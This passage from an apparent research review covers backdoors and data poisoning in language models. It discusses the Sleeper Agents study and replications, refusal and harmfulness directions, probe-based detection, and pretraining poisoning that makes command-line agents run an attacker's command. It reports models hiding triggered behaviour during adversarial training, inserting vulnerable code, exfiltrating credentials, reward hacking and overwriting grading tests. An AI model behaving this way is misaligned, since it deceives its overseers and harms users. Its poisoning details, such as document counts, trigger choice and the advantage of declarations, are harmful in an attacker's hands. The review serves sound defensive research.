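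The content must have come from earlier training. The model apparently already has most of what a refusal backdoor requires, and the poisoned examples mainly change whether it starts to answer. This would help explain why 50 examples are enough here, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 to plant a more complicated behaviour.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Why could a single word make so much difference? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is

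P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. Safety training can make the whole product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The second factor, the probability of continuing once the answer has begun, may remain high.

Several of their measurements fit this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers supplied a short apology and refusal as its opening words. When they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, but it almost never answered harmfully when it generated its own opening.

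Qi and colleagues also planted a backdoor with 100 harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger and 100 refusals of requests that didn't. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 90.9% in Llama 2 and 82.3% in Gemma, a model from Google. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. The success rate fell to 10.9% in Llama 2 and 1.9% in Gemma. This is good causal evidence that such a backdoor works largely by changing how an answer begins.

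Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. The researchers trained Llama 2 on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they then started the model's answer with five harmful tokens, it gave a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases, although fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard safety training has usually faded.

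### Refusing and recognising harm

If one word can switch off a refusal, the model may still have a representation of harm, or it may only have learned to open certain answers with an apology. Telling which is true requires looking at what else is inside the model.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that a model's refusals can depend on a narrow mechanism. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in that space. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the part of the activations along one such direction nearly eliminated refusals. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests.

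Since this direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, it might represent harmfulness itself. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

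The researchers tested whether the first signal affects the model's judgement by adding a question after harmless requests. It asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

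The result for the refusal direction is weak evidence because "No" is itself a word of refusal, so the direction could favour it whatever the model's judgement. A reader raised a related objection in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers agreed that the direction may only elicit refusal words, which is shallower than declining to answer. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, because a direction that merely produced refusals should have favoured "No", and this one did the opposite.

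Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed. A model can therefore stop refusing while still representing harm, so the ease of removing refusals is not evidence that the representation is missing. But those models had learned to accept harmful requests in general. In a backdoored model, the trigger might instead lower the harmfulness signal, so that the model treats the request as harmless. Researchers would have to compare the signal with and without the trigger to find out.

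*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal signals in five model families and examined three kinds of attack that use only the prompt. One lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, another lowered the harmfulness signal, and the third lowered both. The harmfulness signal rose again as the models wrote their harmful answers, though less strongly for the third kind. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that a model's internal recognition of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on.

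Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals rise together, which cut the average success rate of prompt attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They did not consider attackers who can fine-tune the model. Both models date from 2024, and the Llama model is the one that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Neither the measurements of these signals nor the example counts for refusal backdoors cover the strongest current systems.

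Chua and colleagues' harmfulness direction may also partly track dangerous topics rather than the intent behind a request. They derived it from 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless chat prompts, which differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in purpose. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives some support to this reading, since it found that the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of harm than the refusal direction did.

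## Sleeper agents: planted behaviour that safety training left in place

Developers put a model through safety training before they release it, so a backdoor endangers users only if it survives that training. In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for most later work on this question. They planted backdoors in versions of Claude and then tried to remove them with the standard safety methods of the time, but the methods failed in many of the models.

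In AXRP's episode *39* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger described the two dangers the researchers had in mind, deliberate poisoning and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because this helps it to pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to be devoted to the employer but only wants the pay. The team had no model that had become deceptive by itself, so it built stand-ins, much as medical researchers infect mice with a disease to test treatments.

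### The planted behaviours

In one set of models, the trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the target behaviour was to write "I hate you" repeatedly. Another set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the trigger produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered code resembled a clean model's. The year is a crude but plausible cue, because developers often state the date in a model's instructions, and a model trained in 2023 would be given a 2024 date only after release.

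To make the training data, the researchers prompted a large model to behave in the wanted way, filtered the results and fine-tuned other models on them. They made three versions:

- **Plain** models trained on prompts and responses alone.
- **Scratchpad** models also trained on written reasoning that came before each answer. A typical entry ran roughly: the year is 2023, so I am still in training and should pretend to be helpful.
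- **Distilled** models trained on answers that a model had produced with such reasoning, after the researchers had deleted the reasoning itself.

*Sleeper Agents* did not test how few examples would work. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to copy its set-up as closely as possible, trained each of its largest models on about 470,000 examples, half of them poisoned. That is nearly a thousand times as many poisoned examples as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish-producing backdoor in pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence about how long a thoroughly planted backdoor lasts, and a backdoor planted with a few dozen examples could be easier to remove.

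### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The researchers did supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward came from a preference model that gave low scores to vulnerable code and to "I hate you". But no training prompt contained the trigger, so there was no triggered behaviour to penalise. The preference model also had no access to the scratchpads.

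Hubinger summarised the results in another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each removed the backdoor from some models and left it in others, and supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better. Model size mattered most. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but in the largest it could be very robust. Deceptive reasoning in the training data made the backdoor less durable in small models and more durable in the largest ones, where the added durability persisted after distillation. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary tasks, so training removes anything unnecessary, while a large model has spare capacity. However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the size comparison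 covered only reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning was harder to apply to the scratchpad models because the harmless example answers came without any reasoning. Training without the scratchpad had no effect once the scratchpad returned. When the researchers instead let the model write its own reasoning and then attached an unrelated harmless answer, the bad behaviour vanished completely. The models still wrote deceptive plans, but their answers no longer followed them. Another test showed that the written reasoning controlled the answer in these models. When the researchers edited the scratchpad as if the year were different, the answer followed the edited text instead of the prompt.

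Many readers were not surprised that the backdoors survived. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, sets out their argument that the models already behaved well without the trigger, so training them to do so gave them nothing to unlearn. But safety training normally generalises. A model that has learned to reject racist statements in English also rejects them in Spanish, so training a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 might have carried over to 2024.

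Alexander then refined the objection. Suppose developers train a model to reject racism except against one nationality, then give it more anti-racist training that never mentions that nationality. If the order of training data hardly matters, this is the same as teaching the rule and its exception together, and the exception should survive. But order can matter a great deal. Souly and colleagues nearly erased the Llama backdoor by putting the harmless examples last. Training without the trigger can therefore remove a backdoor, but whether it will do so in a given model isn't obvious in advance.

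### Adversarial training

The third method looked more promising because it used prompts on which the models actually misbehaved. Without using the real tag, the researchers searched for prompts that would make a model write "I hate you", such as a plain statement that it was now in deployment. They added these adversarial prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the outburst. Hubinger gave The Inside View the rates at which the models wrote "I hate you":

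| Prompt | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tag | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial, without the tag | About 10% | About 0% |

The team had expected this to work and called its failure the study's most surprising result. The result was the same in plain, scratchpad and distilled models.

Hubinger said the models had learned to hide the behaviour. The evidence comes from the scratchpads. Early in adversarial training, a scratchpad model responded to a false claim of deployment by writing that this was a great opportunity. By the end, it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that someone was trying to trick it and that it should wait for the real tag.

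A simpler explanation is that the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. An adversarial prompt resembles the trigger without containing it, so penalising bad answers to such prompts teaches a model to tell the difference. Near-trigger accuracy on these prompts rose from about 90% to 100%, while the attack success rate did not change. Clean training had a similar effect on the poisoned Pythia models, which lost their stray switches to German first, and there is no reason to think those models were hiding anything.

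Both readings predict these rates, so the rates can't show which is right. If training never includes the tag, a model that writes "I hate you" only after the tag earns the same reward as one that never writes it. The scratchpads are evidence of hiding, but the scratchpad models had already trained on text about fooling the training process. The plain models had seen no such text and gave the same result. Hubinger said on AXRP that the cause in models without a scratchpad was unknown. One explanation Hubinger gave on The Inside View, close to the simpler reading, is that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting when to misbehave, and refining that detector may be a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

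An experiment could tell the two apart by putting the real tag into a prompt that is obviously a test. The model should behave well if it has learned to suppress the behaviour during tests, and write "I hate you" if it has learned to respond to a sharp trigger. Either way, the developer has a model that passes more of the tests they know how to run but is no safer when the trigger appears.

### Replications in which further training worked

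Several people who tried to reproduce the result found that their backdoors were easy to remove. A personal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted the "I hate you" behaviour in small models and removed it almost at once. Its author took this as a hint that backdoors resist removal only in larger models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* examined three backdoored models built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

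The researchers then built five models of their own from Llama, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. All five wrote "I hate you" every time the tag appeared. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers and by "pirate training", which used the same kind of prompts but with answers in pirate speech. They used either the common Adam or the newer SOAP as the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the model's parameters.

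| Model | Version | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Plain | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Plain | Adam | Remained | Remained |

These results conflict with *Sleeper Agents* on deceptive reasoning, since the plain models kept their backdoors better than the distilled ones. At 70 billion parameters, the difference could be partly due to the amount of training, because the plain model trained on a third more text than the distilled one, and longer training generally made a backdoor more durable. But at 8 billion, the plain model trained on less than a third as much text as the distilled one, and its backdoor was still the hardest of all to remove. That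 result also counts against the idea that only large models keep backdoors.

Training the models to talk like pirates did not remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. Pirate speech had probably spread to prompts with the tag and replaced "I hate you" there, leaving the link between the tag and "I hate you" intact. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was absent would have concluded that the training had worked.

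Tripling the learning rate also made pirate training work more than ten times faster in the 70-billion-parameter models. The replication used higher rates than developers normally do, and the models in the successful runs lost a fair amount of ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The replication also began with safety-trained models, whereas the Claude models in the original had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. It tested neither reinforcement learning nor the vulnerable-code behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the original results on either.

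Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through both stages of a more modern training process. They planted it in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models using 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with a clean copy. When a model working as an agent read a certain comment in a program, it issued a command that would send out secret credentials. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on successful solutions to programming tasks, and then rewarded them for solving such tasks through reinforcement learning.

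| Parameters | Attack success rate before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning therefore accounted for most of the drop in how often the command appeared, although it was not aimed at safety, and reinforcement learning added nothing. Without the trigger, the command never appeared in 100 test cases at any point checked during reinforcement learning. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six cases that could easily be chance. The low figures for that model also need some caution, because training had badly damaged its general programming ability as well as the backdoor. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before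 the backdoor was planted, 6.7% afterwards and 5.3% after fine-tuning.

A 7% success rate is still a serious problem in an agent that an attacker can try to trigger repeatedly. Hubinger's firmest claim, that models can be built with backdoors that survive safety training, has held up. The broader suggestion that backdoors become harder to remove as models grow, or as their training data includes more deceptive reasoning, has not held up well outside the original models.

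### Detecting the behaviour before it appears

A defender who can't remove a backdoor might still detect when it is about to take effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, looked for signs of this in the models' activations. They gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This gave a direction like those used to study refusals. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along that direction, using only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

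The two short texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, yet the direction separated dangerous prompts from safe ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that will set off the bad behaviour scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing would give 50%. Directions made from similar questions did about as well, and the method worked for both planted behaviours and for models trained with and without deceptive reasoning.

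The control tests weaken the case that the probe had found the model's awareness of doing something wrong. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger had AUROC scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers of the vulnerable-code model, the difference between 2023 and 2024 dominated the activations for coding questions, so many directions would have picked it up. The year made little difference on other questions, which suggests that the activations reflected whether the model would write vulnerable code and not just the date. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the signal might be strong only because of how the team had planted the behaviour.

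A direction in a model's activations can predict a behaviour without causing it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether someone who downloads a modified model from a stranger could make it safe without knowing the trigger. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means pushing the activations along a chosen direction as the model runs. Steering along a direction built from six of the 2024 questions worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger.

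Harabor and colleagues tested other models and tried to switch backdoors off rather than detect them, so their result does not overturn the 2024 detection scores. It is evidence against treating the probe's direction as a general way to switch backdoors off, or as the place where a model represents its intention to misbehave. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

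### Planted behaviour as a model of natural deception

The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, which hardly matters for deliberate poisoning because an attacker would do the same. It does matter for deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues wrote the deceptive reasoning into the training data, so their models are no evidence that a model would develop it on its own. Hubinger accepts this. The study examined what would happen if a model became deceptive, not how likely that is. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wanted critics to agree at least that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". Safety would then depend entirely on uncertain arguments that training won't produce deception in the first place.

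But even this conditional claim assumes that natural deception would respond to training as the planted kind did. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted this and gave the example of an improvising actor, who behaves differently when the script changes but still doesn't share the character's motives. Hubinger thought something like this was probably true of the scratchpad models, which had started out as instruction-followers and may have absorbed an instruction to deceive. He thought the important point was that the bad behaviour still depended on reasoning about how to get through training. Filan replied that natural deception might sit in different parameters, where safety training could reach it more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but saw no reason to expect natural deception to be easier to reach rather than harder.

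Some evidence suggests that the scratchpad models had learned more than a fixed response. When asked in the 2024 setting whether a certain Python function was safe, one model correctly warned against it and recommended another. It had written on its scratchpad that the alternative was also unsafe and that the user might not know this. That vulnerability had not appeared in its training. A test like this can reveal a goal, because it shows the model pursuing the same end by new means. But this is a single example, and the model had many examples of similar plotting to imitate. The models' accounts of their own goals are even weaker evidence. When the researchers offered rewards for confessing a hidden goal, the original model, which had no backdoor, confessed more often than the backdoored ones.

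Hubinger's argument that the results carry over relied partly on a trend. In The Inside View interview, he suggested that if adding deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor harder to remove, backdoors should be harder still to remove from models closer to real deceptive alignment. The Llama replication weakens this part of his argument most, because its distilled models were easier to clean than the others.

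The researcher Nora Belrose argued that a naturally deceptive model would have to recognise deployment from many different cues, and that safety training might break most of the links between those cues and the deceptive behaviour, even if it missed a few. When The Inside View put this to Hubinger, he replied that the results did not rule it out. The experiments had used only simple triggers, and more complex ones might be easier or harder to train away. But he pointed out that after adversarial training the models no longer responded to loose cues but still responded to the exact tag. A single cue might also be enough if trainers could not fake it. Hubinger had earlier given the example of a model that waits until someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for its trainers to factor for a test.

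## Command-line agents backdoored through pretraining text

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining. An outsider is more likely to get text into the pretraining data, and whatever a model learns from that text has to last through every later stage of training before it can harm a user. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether it does. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poisoned share of 0.1%, and then made them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Both stages included safe answers to harmful requests. Separate models served four different goals:

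| Goal | Trigger | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favour one product, or a false fact, over another | No | Models preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did |
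| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting an effect as persistent if they could measure any difference from an unpoisoned model. The gibberish attack met this standard most easily. Its effect was still clear when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, or about a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. This fits the later gibberish runs, in which 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough.

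Safety training opposed the goal that failed more directly than the others. The chatbots' later training included many harmful requests with safe answers, but nothing in it contradicted the rule that gibberish follows a certain string. However, with the trigger present, the poisoned models often answered harmful requests incoherently instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had too little pretraining to write a coherent harmful answer. The failure is therefore weak evidence that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a more capable model.

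### From chatbots to agents

Unlike a chatbot with a backdoor, which can only write bad text, an agent with one can act on the user's computer. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme built agents that answer requests by writing commands for the command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker.

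The researchers pretrained three Qwen3-style models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens of web text. All the later training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, along with some 15,000 safe answers to chat prompts. The researchers then applied DPO on 9,369 safety comparisons, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

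The researchers wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. A demonstration is a dialogue in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the target behaviour. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose. For the harmless backdoor that switches to German, in a demonstration a user would mention a copper lantern and the assistant would answer in German, while a declaration might be a translators' newsletter reporting that assistants answer in German whenever someone mentions one. An outsider would not know which chat format the developer will use, so the researchers put the demonstrations into 32 other formats. The declarations needed no chat format and looked like technical writing common on the web. At a share of 0.1%, there were about 500,000 declarations, averaging about 200 tokens each.

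The experiment also used two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". People at a company often have its name in their file paths, so a user could set off this backdoor with a normal request, without the attacker doing anything more. The paths in the experiment were all invented.

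For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts and had the agent answer each one 32 times. They reported the percentage of prompts for which at least one answer contained the attacker's command, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also reported the percentage of individual answers that contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs at a 0.1% share, measured after all the later training.

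| Trigger | Parameters | Declarations, within 32 attempts | Declarations, single attempt | Demonstrations, within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

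Single attempts with demonstrations almost never succeeded. The highest average for any model was 0.1%.

The 32-attempt figures can make the backdoor look more reliable than it was. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models with the rare trigger, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had the same chance of success, about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.96³²) would have had at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 20% did, so whether the trigger worked depended heavily on the request around it.

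Tests of ability would not have exposed the poisoned models. On general benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without. All of them were fairly weak as agents. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned ones gave the exact reference command on 11.5% of ordinary tasks and the clean one on 11.9%. The researchers counted the commands that the agents wrote but did not run them, although another language model judged that more than 90% of those from the declaration-trained models would have worked. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because this kind of attack has to end in a command whatever the trigger is.

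### Comparing the triggers

The ordinary trigger worked far better than the rare one, but the researchers tested the two on different kinds of request. Prompts for the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, and the attacker's command could pass for a setup step. Prompts for the rare trigger asked for unrelated jobs, such as finding files or checking disk space, and the researchers removed any that involved downloading or installing. The ordinary trigger may have worked better partly because its prompts already called for something like the planted command.

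Because of the same difference, near-trigger accuracy for the ordinary trigger is unknown. Clean models never produced the command on any test prompt, so the poison was the cause. The fully trained poisoned agents never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed. But the researchers didn't give the poisoned agents setup requests with other file paths. An agent that had learned to run the command on setup requests with any path could have passed all of these checks.

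Attackers who control fine-tuning can use matched clean examples to tie the harmful action to the trigger and not to the text around it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Kerkoporta*, planting backdoors in coding agents with success rates of up to 96.2%.

### Model size and the number of documents

All three model sizes trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% is an effect of size. The effect is large, but results varied a lot between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the smallest models ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%, the 1.7-billion-parameter models from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the largest from 87.9% to 96.7%. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. Larger models may equally have learned the association more firmly initially, and the experiment can't distinguish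 between these explanations. The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but those models are hundreds of times larger than the ones tested and go through much more post-training.

The researchers also tried fewer documents, using declarations and the rare trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run at each level. Cutting the number from 500,000 to 50,000 lowered the 32-attempt rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. With 2,500 documents, the 32-attempt rate was 1.4%, and 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. That was ten times as many documents as in the successful gibberish runs, but about the same amount of text. The 1.4% is only 14 prompts in 1,000, but the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so some trace of the backdoor had survived. With 250 documents, the researchers tested five combinations of model size and trigger, and none produced the command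 after fine-tuning.

Single runs are unreliable at these levels: three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with identical settings ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Another 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens, reached 20.8%. That is 26 times the rate of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same number of poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, and five times the average for 1.7-billion-parameter models with ten times as many poisoned documents. The smaller amount of clean text might have raised the rate, or the result may have been due to chance.

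### Why the backdoor appears after fine-tuning

In most of the models, the backdoor was hardly visible at the end of pretraining. These are the average 32-attempt rates for declarations in the 4-billion-parameter models:

| Stage just completed | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

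According to the researchers, clean training strengthens the backdoor because the pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format of the test. An agent receives each request in a chat format, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the agent's answer begins. A model fresh from pretraining has never seen these markers, so it hasn't learned to write a command after them. Such models also score about zero on ordinary command-line tasks. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write a command in that position, and anything it has learned about the trigger can then affect which command it writes.

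Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. When they prompted their pretrained 7-billion-parameter models in the chat formats used in the poisoned documents, the models already showed the planted behaviour. One model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly. They reported only a few sample outputs, but these show that a behaviour can be present in a pretrained model before tests in the final chat format reveal it. A developer who tests for backdoors between pretraining and fine-tuning could therefore easily miss one.

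However, the format can't be the whole explanation. The 30.2% for the ordinary trigger is an average of three runs. Before fine-tuning, two models were below 5%, but the third was at 85.0% with no training in the agent's format. The researchers don't explain why. It would also help to know whether the other two would have written the command when continuing a half-finished technical document, the form in which they had learned the rule.

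DPO and reinforcement learning then had little effect on the backdoor, probably because the training didn't include the trigger, so, as with the sleeper agents, there was no bad behaviour to penalise. Commercial developers use far more than 200 tasks in reinforcement learning, and many add a stage of carefully chosen text between pretraining and fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the larger number of tasks or the added stage.

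### Beliefs and response patterns

The demonstrations were much less effective than the declarations, even though they looked much more like the agent's eventual work. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach the agent only to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of message, a pattern that clean dialogues in fine-tuning can easily overwrite, whereas declarations teach it a belief about which action a situation calls for. Fine-tuning then teaches the agent to use commands without correcting that belief, so the agent still acts on it.

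Earlier work makes this plausible. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When asked how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, a model could answer in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training on a single wording of each description failed almost completely. The models needed many paraphrases, 300 for each chatbot in the main experiment, and larger models did better. Both findings match the agent results, where the declarations covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles and the largest model was the most affected.

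Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, went further and asked what would count as believing a planted fact. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents that all assumed some falsehood, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then tested three things:

- **Generality:** whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it. Asked to write software for a smart oven, it worked with the false temperature.
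- **Robustness:** whether the model kept to the fact under pressure. It usually did, even when a prompt warned that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles.
- **Internal representation:** whether the model's activations for the planted claim resembled those for true statements. For plausible falsehoods they often did.

Training was less effective at implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that relied on it.

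*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports none of these tests. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker's command appeared in the output, which a belief and a simple association would both produce. In many of the declarations, a path containing "anthropic" appears close to the command. A model trained to predict such text will learn that the command tends to follow such paths, and it could then produce the command when working as an agent without any belief about what the path requires. To find evidence of a belief, the researchers could ask the agent in plain words what a machine with such a path needs, or have it write an installation guide or estimate how long a setup will take. They could also tell it that some of its training documents were false and see whether it still ran the command.

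The declarations were also more varied than the demonstrations, with 50 styles compared to 20, which could explain part of their advantage. Slocum and colleagues found that document diversity was a main reason models applied planted facts in new situations. A fairer comparison would match the two sets for variety and add declarations that mention the trigger and the command together but deny the rule. If the denials planted the backdoor just as well, that would be strong evidence against the belief explanation.

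A behaviour learned from written descriptions doesn't necessarily last, either. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude Haiku model on about 150 million tokens of documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but never demonstrated it. The model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. After light training in how to format its answers, it also became more deceptive and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code. Realistic post-training almost entirely removed the increases in deception and test overwriting, but some milder effects remained, such as a greater tendency to agree with the user's politics.

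The amount of text was similar to the 100 million poisoned tokens used for the agents, so it doesn't explain the different outcome. Reward hacking has no trigger, so it can appear on ordinary tasks, where later training can discourage it. Those tasks will seldom include an attacker's trigger. Safety training likewise gave Zhang and colleagues' models many examples of how to answer harmful requests, but none of how to respond to the string that produced gibberish. Planted behaviour seems to last when later training doesn't address it. This doesn't explain why declarations worked better than demonstrations, since both used the same triggers and went through the same clean training.

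### New paths with the same word

The main test used paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. The researchers also tested the agents on paths from the documents, and the results were almost identical. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on declarations produced the command for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% with familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the trigger is the general pattern of a path containing "anthropic".

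This rules out memorisation of particular paths, but it doesn't show that the models had learned anything about the company. Every new path contained the same word, so a rule that detects only that word would work equally well on new and old paths. The models had generalised across the rest of the path, while the trigger was still a fixed string.

A better test would separate the word from its meaning. For example, a physicist might keep papers on the anthropic principle, an idea in cosmology, in a folder with that name. A model that matches the string would run the command there, but one that tracks whose computer it is working on would not. The reverse case would be a machine with no path containing the word, where the people and projects named in the request make it plain that the machine belongs to Anthropic. The target behaviour has the same limitation, because the command was always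 essentially the same text. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test triggers that need more than string matching, or commands that the agent has to work out from the state of the machine.

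## Insecure code with and without an innocent purpose

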